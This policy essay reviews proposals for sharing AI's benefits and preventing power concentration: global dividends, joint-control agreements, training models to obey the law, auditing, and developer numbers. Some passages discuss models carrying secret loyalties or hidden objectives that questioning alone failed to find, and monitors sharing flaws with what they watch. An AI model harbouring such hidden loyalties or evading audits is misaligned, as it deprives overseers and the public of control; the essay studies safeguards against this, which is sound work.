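Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* proposes global taxes on wealth and income that would fall on roughly the richest 1% of people. Part of the revenue would build up a World Sovereign Fund, whose investments would later help pay for education and health. Either plan would require the governments of rich countries to send large sums abroad every year, which their voters might not accept. A Windfall Clause needs only the companies' consent, but it doesn't cover companies that refuse to sign.

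*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines payments with technology transfer, training and efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Under such an arrangement, a country might get income, cheap computing and help adapting models for its hospitals, but not a model's weights or its most dangerous abilities. Withholding these makes sharing less risky, but the country still depends on whoever supplies the computing, because the supplier can withdraw it.

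Control is the hardest to share. Davidson and colleagues suggest agreements like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint committee of the United States, Britain and Canada to manage the development of nuclear weapons. That precedent is awkward because Congress passed a law in 1946 that ended most of the cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A country that wanted lasting influence over AI would need to control something its partners could not do without, such as the Netherlands' lithography machines.

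### Safeguards against a seizure of power

In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI took over the work of soldiers and officials, someone would have to build it to refuse such orders. Cotra's second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise.

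It is hard to specify what obeying the law means for an AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists open questions about which laws should count, in which contexts, and how a model should judge whether an action is likely to break them. A model that refused at the slightest doubt would be useless to a police force, but one that accepted any plausible legal excuse would offer little protection. Forethought suggests a more modest requirement, that AI must not help anyone undermine the constitutional order. Neither requirement would do much good where a dictator writes the laws.

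Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing the training of a model among separate teams and having several people review the code. A company can also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not a secret loyalty already in the model.

Outside auditors looking for such loyalties would need to do more than question the model. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team limited to questioning a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams with access to its training data found it. The developer would have to agree to give this access or be compelled to. *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers an extreme arrangement in which auditors work inside a secure data centre and can't leave or send information out. That would protect the developer's secrets,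 but everyone outside would have to trust the auditors' account of what they saw.

Auditors also need good AI of their own. *Model access for third-parties* uses numbers from the AI Futures Project's model to show how delayed access could hurt them. In its scenario for February 2029, AI makes insiders 84 times as productive at software research, but makes outsiders using models from three months earlier only 9 times as productive. These figures come from a single speculative model, and the post says they probably overstate the gap for other kinds of work. Some outsiders have had better access than customers. For example, before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual restrictions to test.

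Davidson and colleagues would share each kind of capability with a different group:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Few people, under the supervision of several government bodies |
| Hacking | First those who defend critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible, or else representatives of all parties, auditors and foreign governments |

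Legislatures and courts need strong AI too if they are to keep up with a president who has it. Forethought wants the government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and to have systems that automatically report suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee. It also wants Congress's auditors to be able to examine military and intelligence uses. Congress could attach such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year, which a president would find harder to veto than a separate bill. The rules would still fail if the president's party controlled Congress and chose not to investigate. They could also fail if every branch's AI came from the same supplier, since the monitoring systems might share a flaw or secret loyalty with the systems they monitored.

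### More developers or fewer

With more developers, customers, governments and armies depend less on any one of them. But more organisations may also cut corners to stay ahead, and a dangerous model could escape from more places. If each developer independently has a 1% chance per year of having its model weights stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft is 1% with one developer, about 5% with five and about 18% with 20.

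Fewer developers could more easily agree to slow down, and officials would have fewer to inspect. But if only one developer remained and its executives, or the president directing them, abused their power, nobody else would have AI good enough to resist. Every remedy that changes the number of developers involves this trade-off, which is greatest in a merger of the leading projects. A successful break-up might worsen the race among developers, and an agreement to slow down might turn into a cartel.

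Competition law can hinder safety work even when the number of developers stays the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that companies may avoid working together on safety for fear of an antitrust investigation. A narrow exemption could let them share test results and agree to pause training while forbidding discussion of prices or customers. A regulator would have to watch these agreements closely, because a pause in training also delays products that would compete with those already on sale.

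*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* calls the choice between safety and dispersed power a false one. That is too strong for open-weight release, which lets users run a model without depending on its supplier but also lets attackers remove its safeguards. The claim is more accurate for proposals that change who can use, inspect or profit from AI without changing the number of developers. Vetted access lets auditors, courts and competing researchers use a strong model without the developer publishing its weights. Who owns an AI matters less if it refuses illegal orders and outsiders can verify how it was trained. Small analog models let many people study a developer's methods at little risk.

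Permits to build chips and robots might ease both problems. A government could limit the number of permits to slow a race, auction them, and share the revenue among its citizens. The richest companies could outbid everyone else, so the government would also need to cap how many permits each company could hold.

Sharing money conflicts least with safety. A country could receive a new medicine and a share of its profits without getting the model that designed it, which might also be able to design a pathogen. But the country would still have no say over what the model's owner did next.
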